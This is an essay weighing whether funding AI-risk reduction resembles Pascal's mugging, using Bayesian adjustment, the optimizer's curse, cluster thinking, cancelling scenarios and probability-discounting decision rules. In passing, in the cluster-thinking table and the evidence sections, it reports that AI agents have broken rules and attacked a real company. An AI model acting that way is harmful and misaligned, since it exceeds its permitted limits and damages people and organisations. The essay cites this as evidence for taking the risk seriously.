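Steven Kaas gave the main reply in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). MIRI paid for the post, and Karnofsky gave feedback on it. Kaas accepts that donors should mark down noisy estimates, but argues that only an extreme prior could turn a good existential risk charity into a bad one.

A normal distribution has thin tails, so very large values are almost impossible. In the example above, a gift that really saves 1,000 lives lies 100 standard deviations from the average. The donor's prior probability for such gifts has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. Kaas reports Yudkowsky's observation that an estimate so far from the prior should almost never occur, and that when one does, it is a strong reason to doubt the prior.

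Known differences in cost-effectiveness are also evidence against a thin-tailed prior. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A normal prior, which has thin tails, gives a charity less than one chance in a hundred billion of being more than seven standard deviations above the mean. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates but said that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugger's case.

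A fat-tailed prior makes large values rare without ruling them out. Kaas considers one in which charities that are ten times as valuable are about 32 times rarer. The table shows the earlier example recalculated with a prior of that shape and the same average of one life.

| Claim (lives) | Typical error | Adjusted, thin-tailed prior | Adjusted, fat-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | About 970 |
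| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.01 | About 970,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Replacing the thin tail with a fat one raises the estimate in the first row from 11 to about 970. But when the error is as large as the claim, both priors give an estimate of about one life. A fat tail therefore gives strong evidence more weight without making up for weak evidence. Karnofsky, defending his own conclusions, similarly thought they would survive any reasonable prior in which the probability of a large impact falls faster than the impact rises, as it does here. If the probability falls more slowly than that, the largest imaginable payoffs dominate every calculation, which then favours paying the mugger. Kaas discusses several solutions to that problem, including an upper limit on value and Hanson's leverage penalty, but doesn't settle on one.

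An estimate of what AI safety work achieves is more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten or more than by only 10%. If the truth lies within a factor of ten of the estimate about two times in three, the fat-tailed prior cuts a large claim by a factor of about 200, so an estimate of a million lives saved falls to 5,000. If the truth lies within a factor of a hundred about two times in three, the same estimate falls to about four lives.

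Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, which counts 10^14 future lives, was 100 lives for every $100 spent on AI. Dividing that by 200 leaves half a life per $100, still twenty times what malaria nets achieve. If errors of a factor of a hundred were typical, the formula would leave little more than an ordinary charity achieves. The estimate depends on a guess about what $1 billion of spending would prevent, and nobody can say whether that guess is likely to be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. So we cannot use the formula to determine whether the case for AI spending survives, though it shows how much the result depends on the size of the likely error.

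Kaas assumes that a charity does either as much good as estimated or none. He cites a talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that AI risk research saves eight people now alive, in expectation, for every dollar. Aid charities save about one for every $1,000, so the research would save more lives per dollar in expectation unless her estimate had less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being right. But Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply that the research saves 100,000 times fewer present lives per dollar than Salamon estimated, which is fewer than aid charities save even before any markdown.

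Two of his other points are stronger. The first is that evidence can quickly overcome a low prior. The odds against a given stranger in a foreign city being your neighbour may be billions to one, yet you are nearly certain as soon as you see her face. The second is that an estimate shouldn't be marked down twice. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose a low figure for the risk, so a reader who discounts their result because experts exaggerate is correcting for the same thing again.

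Nor had Karnofsky claimed that his adjustment defeated the whole cause, as a comment under Kaas's post observes.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A donor who compares many causes has a further reason to mark down the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the option it belongs to is worth nothing.

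The option with the highest estimated value tends to rank first partly because someone overestimated it. A reader of *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, compared this to bidding for a building contract, where the lowest bidder is probably the one who underestimated the cost. The post itself stresses that choosing the top option may still be the best available decision, and that the mistake is to take its estimate at face value.

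The curse does more damage when some options are more uncertain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 projects. The true effects of all 30 came from the same range, but the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose one of these speculative projects 93% of the time, though a better-studied project would usually have been the right choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives.

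Smith and Winkler's correction multiplies each estimate by a factor that depends on the errors and on how much the true effects vary:

factor = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

This correction is Karnofsky's formula with a prior mean of zero. In the simulation, it multiplies estimates by 0.8 for well-studied projects and by 0.2 for speculative ones. The evaluator saved more lives with this correction than with any of the simpler rules.

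Brennan, writing for Thing of Things, says that under fairly reasonable assumptions it is always better to choose a non-speculative project, "no matter how much better the speculative intervention looks". That goes further than titotal's simulation, in which a speculative project is the better choice once it scores four times as high as a well-studied one. The simulation assumes that speculative projects are no better on average than well-studied ones. If the true effects of speculative projects vary more widely, as the effects of work on extinction might, the discount is smaller.

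A comment quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises this worry about AI, since people know far less about the value of safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor families cash. AI work beats pandemic preparedness by 5,000 to 1 on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. When errors are larger than the real differences between projects, a tenfold increase in error makes the factor applied to an estimate about a hundred times smaller. If the AI figure is ten times noisier than the pandemic one, its lead therefore falls to 50 to 1. If it is a hundred times noisier, pandemic preparedness comes out slightly ahead.

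Errors that two estimates share, such as a wrong guess about how many people will ever live, matter less because they don't change how the extinction risks rank.

Nobody knows the true spread of effects for AI work, so we can't calculate how far to mark down an estimate of its benefit. Where data exist, evaluators can make a rough adjustment. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies the main estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because that estimate comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. AI safety has no comparable experiment whose results could be marked down.

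### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky later gave a broader account of the reasoning he distrusted. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several angles, works out what each one implies, and gives more weight to the better-supported ones.

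His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space settlement more likely. The sequence thinker calculates an enormous value for the space charity, then marks it down for speculative inputs (95%), a doubtful organisation (75%), unfavourable expert opinion (80%) and a poor record among similar charities (95%). These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original value, but the space charity still wins because the number of future lives is so large. The cluster thinker uses the same facts but counts the calculation as only one point in the space charity's favour, and the doubts about the organisation, the expert opinion and the record of similar charities outweigh it.

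In what Karnofsky calls sandboxing, a poorly supported argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a poorly supported argument that it is ten times as good. He compares a sequence thinker, who relies on a single chain of reasoning, to a drunk person who has found a clever reason to jump from a height. The drunk person should distrust the whole chain, since he would be using the same impaired judgement to estimate how impaired he is.

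His rule doesn't turn uncertain probabilities into tiny ones. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, hold that belief loosely, and let it have only a limited effect on what they do. He also praises sequence thinking for finding new ideas and exposing assumptions, and thinks the world needs more of it.

### Applying cluster thinking to AI

The mugger has only his own sum on his side, so a cluster thinker keeps the wallet. With AI there is more to weigh.

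| Consideration | Which way it points | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert concern | Towards acting | The median AI researcher gives 10%, though superforecasters have given much lower figures for extinction |
| Observed failures | Towards acting | AI agents have broken rules and attacked a real company, but nobody has seen a lasting loss of control |
| Neglect of the problem | Towards acting, less than it once did | Few people worked on it for years, and far more do now |
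| Benefits under ordinary values | Towards large programmes; unclear for a single gift | Depends on how much the work lowers the risk |
| Past predictions of doom | Away | Many predictions have failed, but few resembled this one closely |
| Sums that count all future lives | Towards acting | Little weight, because the inputs are so uncertain |

Neglect is the least obvious of these. If AI safety were such a good opportunity, one might expect someone to have taken it already. Kaas suggests they might not have because thinking about AI risk takes knowledge from many fields, the idea sounds absurd, and preparing for small AI disasters doesn't help much with large ones, whereas work on small asteroids also helps with large asteroids. He admits that each of these reasons is also some evidence that there is no problem.

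Karnofsky relied heavily on the record of past claims. In a remark Kaas quotes, he said that back-of-the-envelope calculations could have made many actions look enormously valuable, but that few had turned out to be. Kaas includes religious prophecies of the end times among the possible examples. He replies that a few failures are only moderate evidence against a claimed 10% chance of success. If ten projects each really had a 10% chance of success, all ten would still fail about a third of the time. Warnings of extinction are also a biased sample, because no one would be left to record a correct one.

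I think the list favours taking AI risk seriously, and removing the last row would hardly change that. The rows are not fully independent, since researchers worry partly because of what they see AI systems do. But AI Impacts collected its 10% figure before the attack on Hugging Face, so at least that figure was not influenced by the attack. The list gives much less support to any particular organisation. To judge one, a donor would need a separate list covering its staff, plans and results. Karnofsky's 2012 critique was largely a list of this kind.

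A serious weakness of cluster thinking is that nobody can check the weights. Karnofsky accepts that he sometimes tells people he can see no flaw in their reasoning but gives it little weight. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) tries to formalize the reasoning, but it uses medians because very fat tails gave averages that Karnofsky considered unrealistically high. A median ignores rare, enormous outcomes, and the dispute over the mugger is about whether to ignore them.

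The method can also favour whatever sounds normal. Karnofsky asks for stronger support the stranger an argument's implications are, though he thinks most people take this much too far. Matthews blames his mistake in 2015 on trust in mainstream institutions and dislike of futuristic ideas, which are two of the signals cluster thinkers favour most.

### Karnofsky's change of view

Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky went on to lead, later made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities. His view had begun to shift by the time of the 2014 essay, which lists several ideas he had at first resisted because they seemed to rest on "naïve chains of logic". These included the views of people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophes were most worrying. He had come to believe that these people had researched the subject more thoroughly than he had thought, and that less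 uncertainty remained about the main inputs.

His stated reason is therefore about the quality of the research. He did not say that he had raised his estimate of the number of future lives, or that he now accepted tiny probabilities. His method gives more weight to better-supported arguments, so he could change his conclusion without changing the method.

This shows that someone who distrusts speculative calculations can still rank AI risk reduction near the top. It is weak evidence that cluster thinking itself favours the cause, because the same person had used the same method a few years earlier and reached a less favourable view. He changed his view because he judged the inputs differently. Another cluster thinker who read the same research and found it unconvincing could still choose to fund vaccines.

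## Do opposite scenarios cancel the case?

Even if we accept an estimate of the good that AI safety work does, we still have to subtract the harm it might do. If the two are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out. Critics raised a similar objection to Pascal's wager.

### The imam's wager

Diderot raised the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager in 1746, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". Islam also promises believers an infinite reward, so Pascal's argument for becoming a Christian is an equally good argument for becoming a Muslim, and nobody can be both.

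Later philosophers added more gods. J. L. Mackie listed those of the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent them by imagining, for every real number x, a God who likes contemplating x more than anything else. Brennan, in Thing of Things, suggests a God of Atheism who hides to test people's scepticism and tortures anyone who believes in him anyway. This God does the most damage to the wager because he punishes belief, which Pascal's God rewards.

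Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several choices have infinite expected value, a person should pick the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. Others favour gods backed by a religious tradition, or the God with the simplest description. Paul Saka answers that Pascal's contemporaries already knew of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, so appealing to tradition still leaves many rivals. Both sides assume that enough evidence could break the tie.

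### How safety work could backfire

Applied to AI, the objection is that for every scenario in which safety work saves the future, there is another in which it does harm. Four of these harmful scenarios come up often.

Safety research may speed up AI. Companies are slow to sell systems that ignore instructions, so research that makes AI more obedient may bring powerful AI to market sooner. *AI Safety* (2024) quotes the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who warns that safety and general capabilities are often "hard to disentangle". The paper goes further with the example of a climber who is four feet off the ground and certain to fall at some point. If someone gives her the chalk she asks for, she will climb higher before she falls, and she will die instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and fails more disastrously as it grows more powerful, safety measures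 that postpone the failure make it worse.

Suppose an early failure would kill a million people and end AI development, while a late one would kill all eight billion. Safety work that prevents the early failure then saves lives only if it leaves less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of the late one. But this result depends mostly on the assumption that the early failure ends development. Unlike an injured climber, who goes home, a company that has an accident can repair the fault and continue, and it would then face the greater danger with less safety research to draw on. The result also depends on failure being certain, and the purpose of safety research is to make failure avoidable.

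Delaying AI may lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year's delay would result in six million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to offset those deaths. A war or pandemic that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented might also occur during the delay.

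A slowdown may hand the lead to worse actors. Americans who make this argument usually mean China. In *But China!*, a Sinica podcast episode about *The God Test*, Robert Wright calls those two words the talking point most likely to lead people astray. The episode's outline contrasts the arms race between cheetahs and gazelles with one against "the rival who can pick up the phone". Governments, unlike animals, can negotiate a joint slowdown. But a country that slows down before its rivals agree to do so still risks losing the lead to them.

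Some futures may be worse than extinction. An AI that kept people alive to torture them, as in Roko's basilisk, would produce one. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the long-term future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad. Preventing extinction is then worth only a fifth of what it would be worth if a good future were certain. If the chances are even, it is worth nothing. This matters far more to someone who counts 10^52 future lives than to someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, since most of them want to go on living.

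### Subtracting b from a

Suppose an act raises the chance of a good outcome by a, raises the chance of an equally bad one by b, and either outcome has size V. The act's value is then:

(a − b) × V

Take an act with a = 10^-3 whose side effects we can estimate to within 10^-4. The difference lies between 0.0009 and 0.0011. If V is eight billion lives, the act saves between 7.2 and 8.8 million of them, so we know it does good, though not exactly how much.

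Now take an act with a = 10^-18. To know that it does good, we would have to know that b is smaller than 10^-18, and nobody can estimate side effects that precisely. Even an estimate accurate to within 10^-12, which is better than anyone could make, could be off by a million times a. If V is 10^52, the act might save 10^40 lives in expectation or lose 10^40. A larger V doesn't help, because it multiplies the harm as much as the good.

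A strict expected-value maximiser could reply that errors in the two directions average out, so a is still left over, and 10^-18 × 10^52 is 10^34 lives. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10^-12, the act is 50.00004% likely to do more good than harm, which is enough for the maximiser. But this reply assumes that the errors average out to zero almost exactly. If they lean towards harm by even slightly more than 10^-18, the maximiser should do the opposite, and nobody could detect a lean that small.

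We can sometimes tell whether a exceeds b even when a is tiny, since a gift's contribution may be tiny only because it is a small share of something larger. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion programme lowers the risk by 10^-5. If it also raised the risk by 10^-6 in some other way, each $100 gift would have an a of 10^-12 and a b of 10^-13, so the good would still outweigh the harm ten to one. A donor who wants to know whether her $100 helps therefore needs to find out whether the programme helps, which is difficult but doesn't require estimates accurate to twelve decimal places.

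The donor's gift also has effects unrelated to the programme. Brennan imagines someone whose main effect on the world is to make a stranger late home from work, so that the stranger and his wife conceive a different child, who becomes the wisest person in history. Such effects could be enormous, but she has exactly as much reason to expect them if she keeps the money. These possibilities do cancel, so she can ignore them.

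### The mugger against the malaria nets

Kokotajlo uses this kind of comparison against the mugger in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* (2018). His mugger claims to come from another dimension, where 10^10^10^10 lives are in danger, and asks for $5 to save them.

Many unlikely things have to be true for the payment to work. Other dimensions must exist that are large enough to hold all those people and easy enough to cross that we can affect them. Their fate must depend on whether one traveller has $5, and he must have picked you to ask. He must also have neither the time nor any gadget to prove his story.

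But the same $5 could go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets. The money might save a child who grows up to invent a way of tunnelling between dimensions, finds 10^10^10^10 people in danger and rescues them. That also takes a long string of unlikely events, but Kokotajlo sees no clear reason to think it less probable than the mugger's story. If it is at least as probable, the mugger has given no reason to pay him instead of buying nets.

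The same comparison doesn't undermine the case for working to prevent extinction. A child saved from malaria might grow up to prevent human extinction, but that route is plainly longer than working on the problem directly. Kokotajlo concludes that an expected-value maximiser can turn down the mugger and still support a reputable organisation that works to prevent extinction.

Kokotajlo doesn't think this settles the matter, because the two chances have to match exactly, as they did in Yudkowsky's story. If paying the mugger had one chance in 10^10^10 of producing the enormous payoff and buying bednets had one in 10^10^10 + 1, paying the mugger would still be overwhelmingly better. He also worries that the comparison never ends, because the expected value of buying a bednet keeps swinging between enormously good and enormously bad as someone considers more and more outlandish consequences.

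AI arguments that count only living people avoid this difficulty. When V is eight billion, a difference in probability of 10^-10 amounts to less than one expected life, so opposite scenarios with nearly equal probabilities effectively cancel. When V is 10^52, the same difference amounts to 10^42 expected lives.

### "Just as plausible"

Cohen claims in *pascals mugging and ai safety* that the symmetry also holds for AI. He says people who predict doom believe that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon and that any work on AI can only hasten it. He calls both beliefs "rank speculation" and says that opposite stories are "just as plausible". AI might bring utopia, in which case we should build it as soon as possible. Or safety-focused research might delay armageddon for decades or centuries, in which case we should do as much of it as we can.

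Cohen's second story is an argument for safety research. He was attacking people who conclude that nobody should work on AI at all. The story counts against them, but it gives no reason to stop funding safety work.

Pascal's rival gods cancel because one rewards what another punishes. Two scenarios for AI cancel only if the same act makes one more likely and the other less likely by an equal amount. The possibility of utopia does count against delaying AI, because every year of waiting postpones the benefits, but it doesn't count against research on making AI controllable, since preventing a catastrophe also makes utopia more likely. Someone who thinks utopia and catastrophe are equally likely gives catastrophe a 50% chance, which is higher than most of the researchers surveyed do.

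### Leben's two catastrophes

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben constructs rival scenarios that do support opposite actions. He begins with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory. In 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler sued to stop its launch, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none said it was impossible. If any chance of infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, nobody could have justified switching the collider on.

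Leben therefore adds a plausibility threshold. People may ignore risks below it, but Pascal's reasoning applies in full to risks above it. Rössler's black hole may fall below the threshold, but Leben thinks the danger from AI is above it. Brennan and Lewis treat a high probability as proof that an argument isn't Pascalian, whereas Leben thinks Pascalian reasoning applies only when the probability is high enough.

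On that reasoning alone, nobody should build a superintelligent AI. But Leben adds that humanity may not survive the threats it faces without one. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", for example, humanity spreads across the universe with the help of AI. Leben puts the probability that humanity needs superintelligence to survive well above the threshold too, though he calls that only a personal credence. The infinite losses from building AI and from not building it then cancel, which leaves ordinary benefits such as an end to poverty, disease and war, so he concludes that we should build it.

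The infinities don't cancel in the way he needs. If building AI and not building it each carry a plausible chance of infinite loss, both have an expected value of minus infinity. Adding an end to poverty to one side still leaves minus infinity, so the finite benefits can't settle the choice. Schlesinger's rule would break the tie by favoring the option whose catastrophe is less likely, but once the probabilities are compared, the threshold no longer matters.

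With finite stakes, the comparison is simple. If building AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and never building it carries a 1% risk, building it causes 720 million more deaths in expectation, even though both risks are plausible. Leben compares his argument to the claim that nuclear weapons have kept the peace since 1945. He doesn't defend that claim, but a government that took it seriously would want to know whether war is more likely with the weapons or without them, not just that it is possible either way.

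People could also delay building AI instead of building it now or never building it. Suppose the 1% risk is spread evenly over a century, and a ten-year pause would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9%, so a is 0.01. The pause would leave humanity without superintelligence for a tenth of the century, so b is 0.001. On these illustrative figures, the pause would save 72 million lives in expectation.

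### Evidence about the danger

Doubting that AI is dangerous lowers the estimated risk but doesn't supply an opposite scenario to offset it. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, lower than the experts' estimate, but that still leaves some risk to reduce. To cancel the case for reducing it, a sceptic needs evidence that a world without advanced AI is about as dangerous, or that efforts to control AI make it more dangerous.

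Humanity's past gives some evidence about the risks of a world without superintelligence. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, according to The New Republic. If natural disasters had posed a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every century, a species would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. This suggests the natural risk is lower, though the evidence is skewed because only a species that survived could examine its own record. The record is also a poor guide to the risks of nuclear war and engineered diseases, which are much newer. Someone who is very worried about those has a better reason to want powerful AI soon than someone who is worried about asteroids.

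AI agents have broken rules and attacked a real company, and many of the people who build AI think it might kill everyone. Neither the mugger's claim nor Cargile's God who loves the number x has support like this. The evidence makes a dangerous AI considerably more credible than one that becomes dangerous only because people tried to control it, though it doesn't establish a probability such as 10%.

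### Evidence about the remedies

Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous still has to decide what to do about it, just as a convert to Christianity still has to choose a church. Brennan notes that many branches of Christianity believe the others are going to hell. People who worry about AI disagree almost as sharply. Some build advanced systems at companies that promise to be careful, while others think those companies are making the danger worse.

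| Remedy | How it could help | How it could do harm | What the direction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI | Systems do what people intend | Companies release stronger systems sooner | Whether control improves faster than capability |
| Building AI with a focus on safety | Researchers test their methods on real systems | One more competitor joins the race | Whether rivals copy the caution or only the speed |
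| One country slows down | More time to solve the problem | A less careful rival takes the lead | How far ahead the country is, and whether rivals would slow down too |
| A joint slowdown | More time, with no change in who leads | Cures arrive later, and other dangers remain | Whether people use the time well, and whether anyone cheats |

Nobody has measured the net effect of any of these remedies. The evidence that AI agents misbehave helps little, since someone could cite it to support any row of the table.

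Uncertainty about whether a gift will help or harm has a large effect on its value. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves 100 lives, most of them in the future. If the money instead has a 51% chance of doing that much good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, it saves two lives in expectation, which is still 80 times what malaria nets achieve. If the odds are reversed, the expected result is two lives lost. One conversation could easily shift a donor's estimate of those odds by two percentage points, which would turn one of the best uses of her money into one of the worst.

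A doctor who is sure that a patient is ill, but can't tell whether a drug will help or harm, doesn't conclude that the patient is well. She looks for a test or a safer drug. A donor can likewise pay for research into which remedies work, or choose one whose possible harm is easier to limit. Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities before release might be an example. If testing delayed every benefit of AI by a month, it would lead to 500,000 deaths on the assumption used above. To offset those deaths, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points, which is 1/1,600 of a 10% risk or 1/16 of a 0.1% risk.

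## Do decision rules that resist tiny probabilities still favour reducing AI risk?

The mugger exploits people who maximise expected value and put no limit on how much value an outcome can have. Philosophers have proposed other decision rules, partly to escape demands like his. Critics who treat the case for reducing AI risk as a mugging should be able to name a rule that justifies rejecting both that case and the mugger's demand.

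Two hypothetical acts make the rules easy to compare. A national programme costs $1 billion and cuts the probability of extinction by 10^-3, from 10% to 9.9%. A private gift costs $1,000 and cuts it by 10^-9. These figures keep Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, but they replace the pair's deliberately low risk estimate of 0.1% with the median AI researcher's estimate of 10%. Both acts therefore look a hundred times more cost-effective than they would with a 0.1% risk.

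If only the eight billion people now alive count, the programme saves eight million lives in expectation and the gift saves eight. At $4,000 a life, malaria nets would save 250,000 lives for the programme's budget and a quarter of a life for the gift. In both cases the AI work saves 32 times as many lives in expectation, so an expected-value maximiser prefers it.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

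The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century treating very small probabilities as zero. Defenders of this rule, called threshold discounting, have to say how small a probability must be to count as zero. Kosonen (2022) reports three answers in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

| Who | Cut-off | Reason | Programme | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, which sensible people ignore | Counts | Ignored |
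| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is than a man of 37 to die within 24 hours, which keeps nobody awake | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Close to the chance of fifty tails in a row | Counts | Counts |

Bradley Monton thinks the cut-off below which probabilities can be ignored is subjective within reason, though he would call a cut-off of one half irrational. His own cut-off, 1 in 2 quadrillion, happens to separate the mugger from the AI case. It is higher than the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal gives the mugger in Bostrom's story, but two million times lower than the 1 in a billion chance for the gift in the AI case.

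Under a cut-off of 10^-6, which is Lewis's cautious limit, the AI programme counts in full and the AI gift counts for nothing, even though a million such gifts would pay for the programme. If a million donors each apply the rule, none of them gives, and the risk stays the same. If a thousand of them pool their money first, the joint gift reaches the cut-off and counts.

One way to choose a cut-off is to ignore any event that you should expect to happen less than once in your life. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests this rule after imagining an offer of 10^100 happy lives that has a 10^-21 chance of being honest. Someone who accepted one such offer every second for sixty years would make 1.9 billion deals and almost certainly never see one succeed.

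This test would exclude the programme as well as the gift, because a country would have to run a thousand programmes of that size to expect one success. The writer admits that it would also exclude seat belts. A commenter added that, under this test, someone who lives eighty years would ignore a disaster that strikes every 80.01 years on average but devote their whole life to preventing one that strikes every 79.99.

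The same commenter proposed an "Inverse Lottery" to exploit people who ignore small risks. Of 10,000 ticket holders, 9,999 receive a dollar each and one has to pay $20,000. Anyone who treats a 1 in 10,000 chance as zero sees the ticket as a free dollar, and the organiser makes $10,001.

### Describing the same risk in smaller pieces

A cut-off also gives different answers depending on how someone describes the danger. A catastrophe with a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of happening in any particular minute. Someone who ignores probabilities below 10^-6 should therefore worry about the risk over the century but ignore the risk in each minute. Even a catastrophe certain to happen at some unknown minute this century would have only a 1 in 53 million chance in each minute, which is also below the cut-off.

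Philosophers call this the redescription problem, and it isn't specific to AI. Another example, from the discussion under *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, is an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. The rule would ignore each disease considered separately, even though their combined risk is a good reason to eat better. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every version of the rule depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and that ignoring even extremely remote ones badly damages our ability to choose rationally.

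One could reply that there is a sensible level at which to describe a choice. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. A driver can reasonably wear a seat belt on every trip as a policy against that risk, without working out the odds for each journey. The writer concludes that wearing seat belts does not justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. That conclusion is fair for an isolated gamble. But a donor can also treat a gift as part of a policy, such as giving each year to whichever efforts seem most likely to prevent disasters, and ask whether the policy has a reasonable chance of doing good.

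### Kosonen on discounting and the far future

Kosonen asks whether threshold discounting defeats longtermism, and uses AI safety as one of her main examples. She considers three ways it might.

The danger might fall below the cut-off. She finds this implausible for AI, since even a very conservative estimate gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this century. She also describes a version of the rule, Tail Discounting, that avoids the redescription problem. It ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces does not change its place in the ranking. If some possible futures are better than extinction and others are worse, and neither group is too unlikely to count, extinction falls in the middle of the ranking and still counts, however improbable it is.

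A second possibility is that ignoring unlikely scenarios, such as space settlement and digital minds, leaves too few future people for AI safety to do more good than bed nets. Kosonen tests this with Greaves and MacAskill's original inputs, on which $10,000 for AI safety cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion and the same money spent on nets saves 2.5 lives. AI safety then does more good if at least 25 billion people will live more than a century from now. With a steady population of 11 billion, that requires humanity to last another 265 years on average, or a yearly extinction risk below about 0.38%. Thorstad's pessimistic estimate of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, so AI safety still does more good than nets. Pandemic prevention would require humanity to last an average of 900,000 years, and asteroid detection about 600 million.

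The remaining difficulty is the donor's own influence. Kosonen describes three possible situations, in which the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does, never happens, or depends on the gift. For our $1,000 gift, the third has a probability of 10^-9, which is below the cut-off of 10^-6. Under State Discounting, her name for a rule that ignores improbable situations, the gift is therefore worthless.

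Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can ignore either improbable outcomes or improbable situations, and the choice matters a great deal here. Extinction and survival are both likely enough to count, and the gift moves 10^-9 of probability from extinction to survival. Someone who ignores improbable outcomes must therefore give the gift its full expected value. Only someone who ignores improbable situations can dismiss the gift, because its chance of making the difference is just 10^-9.

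Kosonen thinks State Discounting has serious faults of its own. In one of her examples, the probability cut-off is just above 2%, and humanity will last a billion years on Earth unless a space programme succeeds. The rule then requires people to choose an option that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse.

| Event | Probability | Programme 1: humanity lasts | Programme 2: humanity lasts |
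|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 does at least as well as Programme 2 in every row. But if we compare each programme with doing nothing and group the events that have the same result, the rule discards Programme 1's 2% chance of five billion years and only a 1% chance from Programme 2. Programme 1 then averages 1.03 billion years and Programme 2 averages 1.04 billion, so the rule favours Programme 2.

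She also gives a case like that of the million donors, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If all of them fire, one will probably succeed. Firing has a small downside, so operators who ignore tiny chances all leave their systems off, and the asteroid strikes. Parfit called such cases Each-We Dilemmas, because each person does better by the theory's standard but together they do worse.

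To avoid this result, the operators must consider whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. Kosonen argues that if donors to AI safety do the same, the gift's small chance of success is no longer discounted. If this collective reasoning is unacceptable, then so is the discounting that depends on it. Either way, she concludes, discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

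Her conclusion depends partly on where the cut-off is. On her inputs, a group that spends $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's cut-off but below Buffon's. A discounter might also accept an occasional Each-We Dilemma in order to ignore the mugger, much as people who follow other rules accept the drawbacks of those rules.

Collective reasoning still lets people refuse Bostrom's mugger. Kosonen notes that even if a googolplex of people paid him, the chance of success would be tiny, as with the wallets in Thornley's story. Many gifts to AI safety, by contrast, can together have more than a tiny chance of success.

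### Putting a ceiling on value

Another way to resist the mugger is to keep every probability and limit the value of what he can offer. Suppose the value of saving N lives is:

N ÷ (N + 10^11)

This function is only an illustration. When the numbers are small, saving 2,000 people is worth almost twice as much as saving 1,000. As the number of lives grows, their total value approaches 1 but never reaches it.

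| Lives saved | Value |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.074 |
| 100 billion | 0.5 |
| 10^16 | 0.99999 |
| 10^52 | 1, almost exactly |

Under this rule, saving 10^52 lives is worth only 13.5 times as much as saving the eight billion people alive today. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, even an unlimited promise from Bostrom's mugger is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a life, or a fifth of a day if a life lasts 20,000 days. Pascal values his wallet at a whole happy day, so he keeps it however much the mugger promises.

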